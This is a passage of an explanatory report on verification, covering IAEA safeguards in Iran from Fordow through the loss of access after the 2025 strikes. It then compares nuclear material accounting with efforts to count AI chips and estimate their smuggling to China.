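Inspectors also followed up published claims about other sites. An open-source report had led them to Lashkar Ab'ad, where the claim of laser enrichment proved correct. At Kolahdouz, an industrial complex in western Tehran, they found no sign of nuclear work. At Lavisan-Shian, a former defence research site, Iran had demolished every building before inspectors took samples in June 2004. The samples contained no nuclear material, but the IAEA warned that the demolition would have made detection very difficult, and it could no longer establish what had gone on there. Visits to military sites such as these depended partly on Iran's goodwill, because the agency's legal authority was limited unless it could show a connection to nuclear material.

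In November 2004 the IAEA could confirm that Iran had accounted for all its declared material, but not yet that Iran had no undeclared material or activity. It expected the second conclusion to take longer than usual because of Iran's record of concealment.

Iran never ratified the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred the case to the Security Council on 4 February 2006. Two days later Iran announced that it would stop applying the protocol. It resumed applying the protocol in January 2016 under a nuclear agreement with six world powers, and stopped again in 2021. Voluntary access ended when relations worsened and inspectors needed it most, as the IAEA's staff had feared in the 1990s.

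### A plant inside a mountain

On 21 September 2009, Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* describes how, on 25 September, the United States, the United Kingdom and France publicly accused Iran of building the plant in secret. American officials said they had followed the site for years before they were confident of its purpose. They believed Iran had written the letter because it had learned that they knew about the site.

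Fordow's discovery differed from Natanz's because governments had found the plant through their own intelligence and chose when to make it public. Governments had become better at sharing intelligence with inspectors since Iraq, but they still decided when to share it.

Inspectors visited on 26 and 27 October. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009) says that Iran let them into every area. They found mounting pads, pipes and electrical cabinets for 16 cascades, which are linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium step by step. The cascades would hold about 3,000 centrifuges in total. No centrifuges had arrived, and Iran said that no uranium had arrived either. A utilities building outside had transformers and water chillers. Iran planned to start the plant in 2011.

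The layout matched detailed design information that several governments had given the IAEA, so the visit was a good check on their intelligence. It was harder to establish when the project began. Iran said it had allocated an existing protected site to the project in the second half of 2007, after threats to bomb Natanz. The IAEA had satellite images of construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and the governments alleged that design work began in 2006. The images could not settle the date, because tunnelling for another purpose would have looked much the same from above.

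The IAEA concluded that the late declaration reduced its confidence that Iran had no other hidden plants under construction. On 27 November the Board adopted a resolution criticizing Iran. Iran's envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said the resolution would lead Iran to end voluntary cooperation, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*.

Natanz, meanwhile, had become closely watched. Inspectors made 31 unannounced visits between March 2007 and November 2009. They read the operator's weighing equipment independently and kept the uranium under seals and cameras. Over nearly a year, 10,412 kg of uranium gas had gone into the machines and 9,894 kg had come out. The IAEA attributed the 518 kg difference mainly to gas held up in the plant's cold traps, which was compatible with the plant's design, and it was about to check the balance at the annual stocktaking. This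 monitoring could not have revealed Fordow, which was about 100 km away and had not yet received any uranium.

### What 3,000 centrifuges were for

American officials argued that Fordow's size was inconsistent with a peaceful programme, comparing its 3,000 centrifuges with the 50,000 or more planned for Natanz. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* criticised the IAEA for adopting Iran's name for the site, the Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant.

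Natanz's output gives a way to test it. In the 346 days to 30 October 2009, the plant made 924 kg of low enriched uranium gas, which contained about 625 kg of uranium. It had 3,936 machines running at the end of that period. At the same rate, Fordow's 3,000 machines would have produced about 500 kg of uranium a year. Iran's power reactor at Bushehr needs about 25 tonnes of uranium oxide fuel a year, containing some 22 tonnes of uranium, so Fordow would have taken more than 40 years to make one year's supply.

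A weapon needs much less material but more enrichment. By the standard formula for enrichment effort, 3,000 machines at the Natanz rate would need nearly three years to produce one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium from natural uranium. Starting with low enriched uranium, they would need about one year and roughly 900 kg of it. Natanz had already made about 1,190 kg, but that stock was under seal. Iran could take it and risk quick detection, or find a separate supply of uranium and wait longer. These times are idealised, since a real plant loses time to breakdowns, though Iran could also have shortened them by installing better machines.

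The comparison is weaker evidence against Iran than it first appears, because even 50,000 machines at Natanz, at 2009 performance, would have needed two to three years to make one year's fuel for Bushehr. Iran also said Fordow was a contingency plant that would keep enrichment going if Natanz were bombed. Fordow's 3,000 machines would have replaced about three-quarters of those then running at Natanz. Strikes in June 2025 confirmed that the threat of attack was real, and secrecy could have protected Fordow from bombing as well as hiding it from inspectors. Fordow's size makes it a poor source of reactor fuel and a plausible source of weapon material, but doesn't show which use Iran's leaders had chosen.

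### When a state must report a new plant

The legal dispute over Fordow concerned Code 3.1, part of the detailed arrangements that accompany a safeguards agreement. The old version had the 180-day deadline. Modified Code 3.1, which the Board endorsed in 1992, requires a state to send preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build a plant or authorises construction, whichever comes first. The state must then add detail during design, construction and commissioning.

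Iran accepted the modified version on 26 February 2003, days after declaring Natanz. In March 2007 it told the IAEA that it would return to the earlier version, arguing that this still applied because its parliament had never ratified the change. If so, Iran reported Fordow on time, because it wrote to the IAEA in September 2009 and the plant was due to start in 2011.

The IAEA answered that Iran could not suspend the rule alone. Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement lets the two sides change the arrangements by mutual consent, but has no provision for one side to withdraw. The agency therefore called Iran's silence about Fordow inconsistent with its obligations, even if Iran had not decided to build the plant until 2007.

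The IAEA has the stronger argument, because a reporting deadline has little effect if a state can cancel it just before it becomes inconvenient. But in March 2009, when the dispute concerned reactors, the agency's own legal adviser said only that withholding design information was inconsistent with the arrangements. He found it difficult to conclude that this in itself breached the safeguards agreement, the Congressional Research Service reports. The Board's resolution on Fordow also made no formal finding of non-compliance.

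Iran's defence depends on when it chose Fordow. If it did so in the second half of 2007, the defence holds only if its suspension of the modified code was valid. If it decided in 2006, as the governments' information about design work suggests, it was by its own account still applying the code and had no excuse. The IAEA asked to interview the project's managers and see the original drawings, but by November 2015 Iran still had not provided all the information the agency wanted about the decision.

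In June 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran to apply the modified code, according to the IAEA (2011). Iran began applying it again only under the 2015 nuclear agreement.

### Why centrifuge plants are hard to spot

Centrifuges need little electricity or space. The halls at Natanz allowed a little over one square metre per machine, so 3,000 machines would fit in about half a football pitch. The table compares a plant of that size with the one Iraq planned at Tarmiya and the reactor Iran planned at Arak. Its area and electricity figures are rough engineering estimates.

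| Plant | Space | Power and heat | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge plant, 3,000 machines (Fordow) | 3,000–4,000 square metres for the machines | Probably well under 1 megawatt of electricity | Traces of uranium, mostly indoors |
| Electromagnetic plant, 90 separators (Tarmiya) | Several large industrial halls | Around 100 megawatts of electricity | Uranium traces, especially when workers clean the separators |
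| Heavy-water reactor (Arak) | A reactor building and cooling equipment | 40 megawatts of heat to remove | Warm water or air from cooling; radioactive gases if a state reprocesses the fuel |

A reactor of Arak's size could make roughly one significant quantity of plutonium a year. Its operator would have to release heat the whole time, which a satellite with an infrared sensor may detect. Reprocessing the fuel would also release krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is hard to trap and that instruments can detect at a distance.

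At Tarmiya, inspectors noticed the power supply before they understood what the plant was for. Fordow needed perhaps a hundredth as much electricity, or less, which an ordinary factory might use. Its centrifuges would also leak very little gas, because the gas is kept below atmospheric pressure and a cracked pipe mostly lets air in.

Construction is easier to see, especially when a state digs into a mountain or excavates halls the size of those at Natanz, but images of a tunnel entrance don't show what is inside. At both sites, satellite images helped analysts check a location they already had reason to study.

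Buying the equipment also leaves evidence. Iranian officials held 13 meetings with the smuggling network between 1994 and 1999, and received parts for 500 centrifuges in two shipments. An Iranian contractor later asked a European dealer for 4,000 magnets suitable for P-2 machines, and hinted at far larger orders to get a better price. Inspectors learned much of this after 2003, years after the first parts had arrived, from interviews, documents and information from other governments. These findings helped them test Iran's account of how its programme had grown.

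## Iran since June 2025: declared material that inspectors can no longer locate

By June 2025 Natanz and Fordow were both publicly known. Inspectors visited Iran's nuclear sites almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), and they had measured nearly all of its most enriched uranium. Israel began bombing the sites on 13 June, the United States joined on 22 June, and by the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw its inspectors. As of late November 2026, Iran had not let them back into any of the bombed plants. Inspectors have lost track of even Iran's declared material, whereas in Iraq in 1990 they could account for what was declared but knew almost nothing about the rest.

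### What Iran held before the attacks

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its Board, puts Iran's enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kg on the day the bombing started. All but about 834 kg of this was uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, and the rest was in other forms. The table shows how the hexafluoride was divided and the most uranium-235 each part could contain.

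| Enriched up to | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235, at most (kg) | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 | 4.0 |
| 20% | 184.1 | 37 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 440.9 | 265 | 10.6 |

The common statement that Iran had enough uranium for ten weapons, if enriched further, comes from the last row. The material in that row is only 5% of the hexafluoride by weight but accounts for well over half of the significant quantities. (Material in the 20% row is counted as highly enriched.) Iran is the only NPT state without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to 60%.

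These accounts were good because the IAEA had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg itself and estimated only the other 8 kg from operating records. Even if that estimate had been completely wrong, the error would have been about a fifth of a significant quantity.

### Why the IAEA cannot close the accounts

Inspectors cannot calculate MUF for this stock today because they have only the opening figure. Iran has not reported what has moved in or out since 13 June 2025, and the IAEA has not measured what is left. MUF might be anywhere from zero to 440.9 kg. Any seals or cameras that survived the bombing might narrow that range, but inspectors would have to reach them first.

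At the end of July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran that verification of its highly enriched uranium was already overdue under the agency's one-month goal. By late November 2026 the gap in verification had grown to 17 months. In January 2026 the agency warned that it would be unable to rule out diversion without reports and access. It said so formally in November, when Director General Rafael Grossi wrote, as quoted by The National, that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material".

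Grossi said that the IAEA could no longer give the assurance that safeguards exist to provide, which is that declared material has not been diverted. He did not say that Iran had diverted anything, as Tabnak (2026), an Iranian news site that published a Persian version of his report, pointed out. The agency and Western governments believe that most of the 60% material survived, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* adds that the IAEA thinks more than 200 kg remains at one site. If so, up to 240 kg, or nearly six significant quantities, could be somewhere else, under rubble or destroyed.

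The damage will make it hard to account for Iran's uranium even if Iran cooperates fully. Inspectors can count, weigh and sample intact containers. But if the bombing burst some of them and mixed a tenth of the stock with concrete and soil, inspectors might be unable to measure that portion well. They would then have to accept Iran's explanation for about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than a significant quantity. Measuring South Africa's uranium took years, even though it was in scrap and waste drums rather than ruins.

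Inspectors have also lost access to facilities beyond the bombed plants. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) records that Iran let inspectors into every undamaged facility that contained nuclear material in the autumn and winter of 2025–26. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, one day after the report's date, and inspections stopped. Since then Iran has admitted inspectors only to the Bushehr power station. They have been unable to visit the Tehran Research Reactor, which uses fuel enriched to 20%.

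Iraq's fuel was easier to recover after a war because the ceasefire terms required Iraq to let inspectors look for it, while Iran has accepted no such terms.

### What satellites can and cannot replace

The IAEA now monitors the bombed sites mainly through commercial satellite images, which show damage well. In March 2026 the agency could see that the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz had been hit and that the heavy-water plant near Arak was badly damaged. It could also locate a damaged structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr.

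Images show much less about the uranium. Before the attacks, Iran kept uranium enriched to 20% and 60% in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and in February 2026 the IAEA reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. The drivers might have been clearing debris, reinforcing the tunnels or removing the uranium. The entire 60% stock weighs about 650 kg as hexafluoride, without its containers, so moving it would not require a conspicuous convoy. The IAEA asked to check the inventory inside, but Iran did not agree. The agency also saw work at Natanz and Fordow but wrote that it could not confirm the purpose without access.

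A newer site shows the same limit. In late November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security, the group that identified Natanz as a centrifuge plant in 2002, described rapid construction inside a mountain at Behjatabad, midway between Isfahan and Natanz. Its analysts dated the first earthmoving to between 7 and 12 December 2025 and the first tunnelling debris to 28 April 2026, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). They could not determine the site's purpose. They thought it might be a missile base, since Iran has built many fortified sites of this kind, but they did not rule out a nuclear purpose. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, so inspectors cannot use complementary access to check.

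### The enrichment plant at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA that it had a new enrichment plant, its fourth, at Isfahan. On the same day, the Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance over older, undeclared sites. The agency asked to see the new plant at once, Iran agreed, and inspectors planned to go on 13 June. Israel started bombing Iran that day, so the inspectors cancelled the visit.

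IAEA inspectors have never been inside the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. It is one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, but the agency does not know exactly where it is, whether it works or whether it contains any uranium. Diplomats have said they believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, though a senior diplomat said its whereabouts remained unknown, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2026). In February 2026 Iran informed the IAEA that the plant had been "subjected to" military attack, which the agency cannot confirm without knowing the plant's location.

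Inspectors had walked through Fordow within five weeks of Iran's 2009 letter about the plant. Seventeen months after the Isfahan declaration, they have learned only the facility's name and city from it.

In February, the IAEA offered to examine the plant's design documents at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran. Iran might have good reasons for keeping people out of a bombed tunnel, but examining documents in Tehran would not have exposed anyone to rubble or contamination. Iran had still not shown the agency the documents by November. The agency would probably have had them long before the attacks if Iran had been applying modified Code 3.1, the early-reporting rule at issue over Fordow. Iran also stopped applying that rule in February 2021.

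### How a missing stock shrinks the plant a state would need

The missing uranium and the missing plant are each a serious problem, and together they are worse, because a state that already has highly enriched uranium needs a much smaller plant to enrich it to weapons grade.

Uranium enriched to 60% is "a short step" from weapons grade, as Reuters puts it, because most of the enrichment work has already been done. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Enriching it to 5% cuts this to 19, and enriching it to 20% cuts it to 4. At 60% there are two atoms of uranium-238 for every three of uranium-235, and at 90%, which is weapons grade, there is one for every nine. A plant that has reached 60% has removed more than 99% of the uranium-238 atoms it would have to remove to reach 90%. The work a plant does is not exactly proportional to the atoms it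 removes, but it is similarly concentrated in the early stages.

This weakens several methods for finding hidden plants. Fordow would have needed about a year to make one significant quantity from low enriched uranium. Starting with uranium enriched to 60%, a far smaller plant could do it in less time. That plant would need less floor space, electricity and equipment, so it would be harder to spot from above or through its purchases. It would also need no secret mine or conversion plant to supply its feed, so inspectors assessing a state as a whole would lose those clues. Because the plant could finish sooner, there would also be less time to detect it.

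Inspectors need the stock to judge how dangerous the plant could be, but they also need to see the plant to interpret the stock. If Iran reopened the tunnels and inspectors found 400 kg of the 60% material, they would normally test whether bomb damage could explain the missing 40 kg. With a plant of unknown location and status nearby, they would also have to ask whether Iran had enriched some of it further there.

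The IAEA also cannot limit the possibilities by counting centrifuges, because it has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles them. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials have said the country stopped enriching because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow. This is plausible for the bombed plants, and the IAEA has not accused Iran of enriching elsewhere, but it cannot check. To make a weapon, Iran would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working device, and the attacks damaged its known conversion plant.

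### Iran's case for keeping inspectors out

On 2 July 2025, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting both damaged and undamaged sites. Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution asking Iran for more information about its uranium.

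In a letter of 2 February 2026, Iran argued that the attacks and the threat of more had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi replied the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats. The IAEA has said throughout that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances, but it has offered to adapt its procedures to Iran's security concerns.

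Iran soon had more reason for its fear. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, two days after Grossi attended a round of talks between Washington and Tehran. Cyprus Mail's *West presses Iran to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) quotes an Iranian statement that there was no "solid guarantee" that information from inspections would not be used for further attacks, since the United States sits on the Board. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in the same week Iran's deputy foreign minister said the agency probably wanted to see how well American weapons had worked.

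Iran's objection to reporting the uranium's location has some merit. The Board's November 2025 resolution asked Grossi for reports that included the "locations" of the stock, and the Board made his February and June 2026 reports public within a week. An attacker could use an accurate entry as a target list. Grossi has promised to protect confidential information, and he could perhaps report quantities without precise places, but he cannot guarantee what a member government's intelligence services will do.

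The argument is less convincing as a reason to stop safeguards altogether. Iran let inspectors into Bushehr in June 2026, weeks after reporting attacks on that site, so it can arrange a safe visit when it wants one. The danger to inspectors also hardly justifies withholding the design of the Isfahan plant from a meeting in a Tehran office, though Iran could say that the drawings would help an attacker. And if a threat of attack were enough to suspend an agreement, the states that most worry their neighbours would most easily be excused from inspection.

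On 17 June 2026, according to Tabnak's text of the IAEA report, Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which a final deal would settle the future of the stock, including by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Trump declared the memorandum finished on 8 July. By November Iran was saying that inspectors could return only as part of a wider political agreement, but Grossi wanted to start with smaller technical steps.

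### The referral to the Security Council

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time since 2006. Twenty-three of its 35 members voted in favour, three voted against (Russia, China and Niger), and eight abstained. Britain, France, Germany and the United States sponsored the resolution.

The formal basis for reporting Iran to the Security Council was the June 2025 finding of non-compliance, which concerned traces of uranium at undeclared sites rather than the missing uranium. The resolution's sponsors argued in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the IAEA's statute obliged the Board to report such a finding, and that the Board had delayed for more than a year to give Iran time. In 1993, the Board reported North Korea on the same day it found the country in non-compliance. The September resolution also sent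 the Council a June 2026 resolution in which the Board told Iran to declare its remaining stock and let inspectors verify it.

The referral has had little practical force. Russia and China can veto new measures, and Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The IAEA and Western governments hold that six older Council resolutions, back in force since September 2025, already require Iran to stop enriching, but Iran considers them void. When the Board met again in November, the four sponsors said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Russia replied that technical steps would not be enough without an end to the fighting and guarantees against new attacks. Iran's deputy foreign minister had already ruled out access until the war ended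 for good.

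## Counting AI chips: how much of the world's stock can be traced

The IAEA had measured nearly all of Iran's enriched uranium before losing track of it. Nobody has kept comparable accounts for AI chips, the specialised processors that companies link by the thousand to train and run large AI systems. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones.

Proposals to track chips start from the possibility that governments will one day agree to limit the most powerful AI systems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that each side would want to check the other's compliance, and that checking chips is a good way to do this because nobody can develop advanced AI without them. The supply chain also depends on very few companies. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company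 TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, which resemble the IAEA's checks for correctness and completeness. Inspectors would check how a state uses the computing power it declares, and they would also have to rule out hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips. Chip accounting helps with the second task because inspectors can compare the number of chips that left the factory with the number in declared buildings to see how many are elsewhere.

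The United States has a more immediate reason to count AI chips. It has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and wants to know whether chips sold elsewhere end up there. Most of the evidence on how well anyone can trace chips comes from its efforts to detect this diversion.

### The chip balance

A country's chip account has the same form as the MUF equation for nuclear material:

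Unlocated chips = (opening stock + made + imported − exported − destroyed) − chips located

If a country starts the year with 10,000 chips, makes none, imports 5,000, exports 1,000 and scraps 200, it should have 13,800. If inspectors find 13,500, somebody has to explain the other 300. For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel out, so the number of chips unaccounted for is the number made, minus those destroyed and those located.

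Chips are discrete items, like fuel assemblies, so if the records are accurate, they should match the physical count exactly. Inspectors would need to count each model separately. Analysts often convert different models into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of an Nvidia H100. This is useful for judging how much a gap matters, but in a combined total, 250 older chips could offset 100 missing new ones.

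No public register supplies the terms of this equation, so researchers have had to estimate them.

### How many chips were smuggled to China

*Diversion and resale* (April 2026), a report by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. It covers only hardware that physically entered the country, so it excludes chips that Chinese companies have rented in data centers abroad, a practice US rules generally allowed at the time.

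Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch estimated the total at both points. For the first, it listed court cases and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, were diverted or missing. Nearly 90% of that computing power comes from two cases, one involving the American server maker Supermicro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and the other involving the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed (about 111,000).

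Neither case is proven. Fortune (2026) reports that the Supermicro co-founder charged in March 2026 has pleaded not guilty, and that the case does not name the company itself. Prosecutors value the servers in the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion. They allege in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and other passages suggest they believe at least half of the total did.

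Epoch discounted the list for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about 25% of smuggling has come to light. It gives a range of 10% to 80%, although a note in the same report lists 10% to 60%.

The estimated number of diverted chips depends more on the detection rate than on any single case. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If investigators and journalists had detected 80% of the trade, the total would be about 190,000. At 25% it would be 600,000, and at 10% it would be 1.5 million. Epoch's diversion estimate has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

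For the resale estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had counted between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024 and spoken to some of them. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025, each typically selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For 2024, multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are unlikely, but the gap between them shows how little the reporting establishes. After allowing for buyers who import chips without a reseller, Epoch reached a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

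Epoch averaged the two sets of simulations, giving more weight to the diversion set. Averaging made the final range narrower than either original range. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. The estimates overlap somewhat, since five cases appear in both lists and some of the chips reporters saw on sale may have come from the Supermicro scheme.

The other two public estimates are lower but well within Epoch's range. One is from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the other from ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology.

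| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

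Epoch's figures are higher in H100-equivalents mainly because Epoch assumes more of the smuggled chips were recent models. The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch took much of its resale method from CNAS.

US officials' estimate in July 2025 was far lower, at only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips in China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). People familiar with US investigations also doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000. Officials seem to have raised their estimate since then. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the authorities now believe billions of dollars' worth of chips have reached Chinese buyers. Even $2 billion would be more than 60,000 chips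 at the roughly $31,000 per chip implied by Epoch's Supermicro figures.

Documented shipments account for far fewer chips than the smuggling estimates. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million and probably containing several hundred chips. There is a strong case that tens of thousands of chips have been smuggled, but estimates in the hundreds of thousands depend on the assumed detection rate and on two unproven allegations.

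### Megaspeed's account

The Megaspeed allegation rests on a chip balance, which compares the chips the company imported with those Nvidia's staff catalogued. Megaspeed started in 2023, so its opening stock was presumably zero. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to count its imports up to November 2025, and Thairath, a Thai news outlet, reports the total as about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion. Epoch quotes Bloomberg's figure that Nvidia's staff had catalogued Megaspeed servers and racks equivalent to some 86,000 chips.

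136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips

This is 37% of the imports, but these chips are not necessarily missing. Any in warehouses count as located, and any that Megaspeed lawfully sold or sent elsewhere count as exports. Crypto News Navigator, citing Bloomberg, reports that an Nvidia official said Nvidia had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the stored chips made up the difference, so they may explain all of it or only a small part.

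Counting by model makes the figures harder to reconcile. More than half of the imports were Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, which means at least 68,000 Blackwells and at most 68,000 older chips. Nvidia's teams reportedly saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centers. If those were part of the same count of 86,000, the teams found around 80,000 older chips, over 10,000 more than the customs data account for. The import figure and the data center count may therefore cover different dates or different purchases, and Bloomberg described the import figure as a minimum. An inspector with these numbers would have good reason to ask questions but could not yet conclude that 50,000 chips had gone to China. Epoch likewise allows for the possibility that none did.

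The allegation remains unproven. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that US authorities had not disclosed any charges as of mid-November 2026. A week later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. Malaysia's prime minister has said there is no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware left his country, but a ministry there is still investigating. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, which relays a Reuters investigation, reports that Megaspeed's internal documents do not show hardware reaching China. The $13.3 billion could not all be counted as imports in the balance, because the contracts cover deposits,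 loans and agreements to supply computing power as well as equipment.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has been less consistent. On 29 October 2026 he told Bloomberg that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one", according to IBTimes UK's *'I Counted Every One of Those Chips'*. On 3 December he told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, but did not believe Megaspeed had done so. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he testified Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed and was still investigating. He also said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked.

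The no-sale list dates from June 2025, but customs data show another batch of Blackwells arriving late that year. Megaspeed also bought from another supplier, so Nvidia's sales records may not cover everything Megaspeed received. In April 2026 a landlord in Malaysia ended Megaspeed's lease and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough to power tens of thousands of chips, to another customer. Any earlier count at the site is therefore out of date.

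In November Megaspeed hired an American law firm to take a full inventory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. A total alone would be of little use, so the firm would have to match the serial number of every chip it finds to a purchase and show where the other purchased chips went.

### Owners and locations

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, although they write "chips". Epoch's 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million at the end of 2025, close to the 20.2 million. The number of physical chips would be smaller, because each recent chip counts as two or more H100-equivalents. The stock has certainly grown since then.

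Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch did not trace to a company, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The Chinese figure is close to the roughly 1.2 million that Epoch's smuggling report implies China had imported legally or made itself. Epoch therefore probably counted the smuggled chips under another owner, perhaps the company that first bought them.

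Knowing who owns a chip is not enough to locate it. A large cloud company has data centers in several countries and can move chips between them without selling any. Epoch has matched only about 15% of the stock to particular buildings, although it looked only for large ones. Megaspeed was a known owner with known suppliers, but the location of 50,000 of its chips is disputed. Owners also rent chips out, so an inspector who finds the right rack may still not know who is using it.

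### Following a chip after it leaves the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten describe a chain-of-custody system that would record the location of every new AI chip through fabrication, testing and packaging, until a technician installs it in a monitored data center. Governments would normally refuse transfers to places outside the system.

Such a record depends on serial numbers, which are useful only if every seller keeps and shares them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to a former Megaspeed executive. A Chinese company had used the rack as collateral for a loan, and the filing listed its serial number. Bloomberg's reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought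 it, citing company policy. A record that could have shown where the rack was diverted probably exists, but outsiders cannot demand it.

With a complete list of serial numbers, inspectors could check a sample. Suppose an operator has registered 100,000 chips and 1,000 are missing. By the formula the IAEA uses for sealed containers, inspectors would need to look for only 230 randomly chosen chips for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. If 50,000 out of 136,000 were missing, ten random checks would find at least one missing 99% of the time. Inspectors would have to pick the numbers from the register and ask to see those chips, because counting whatever the operator shows them would miss the absent ones. They would also have to visit all of an operator's sites at about the same time so that nobody could move chips between them.

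Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips in a declared data center and then install cameras to help check that none leave between visits. Governments could start this immediately, but they would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

Location reporting needs less access. A server at a known place sends a chip a request and times the reply, which the chip produces using a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the request, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, which rules out mainland China. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer, so the method may raise false alarms about honest owners. Its main weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could have another device reply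 from the approved place, and Scher and Thiergart think that chips probably need better protection against tampering first.

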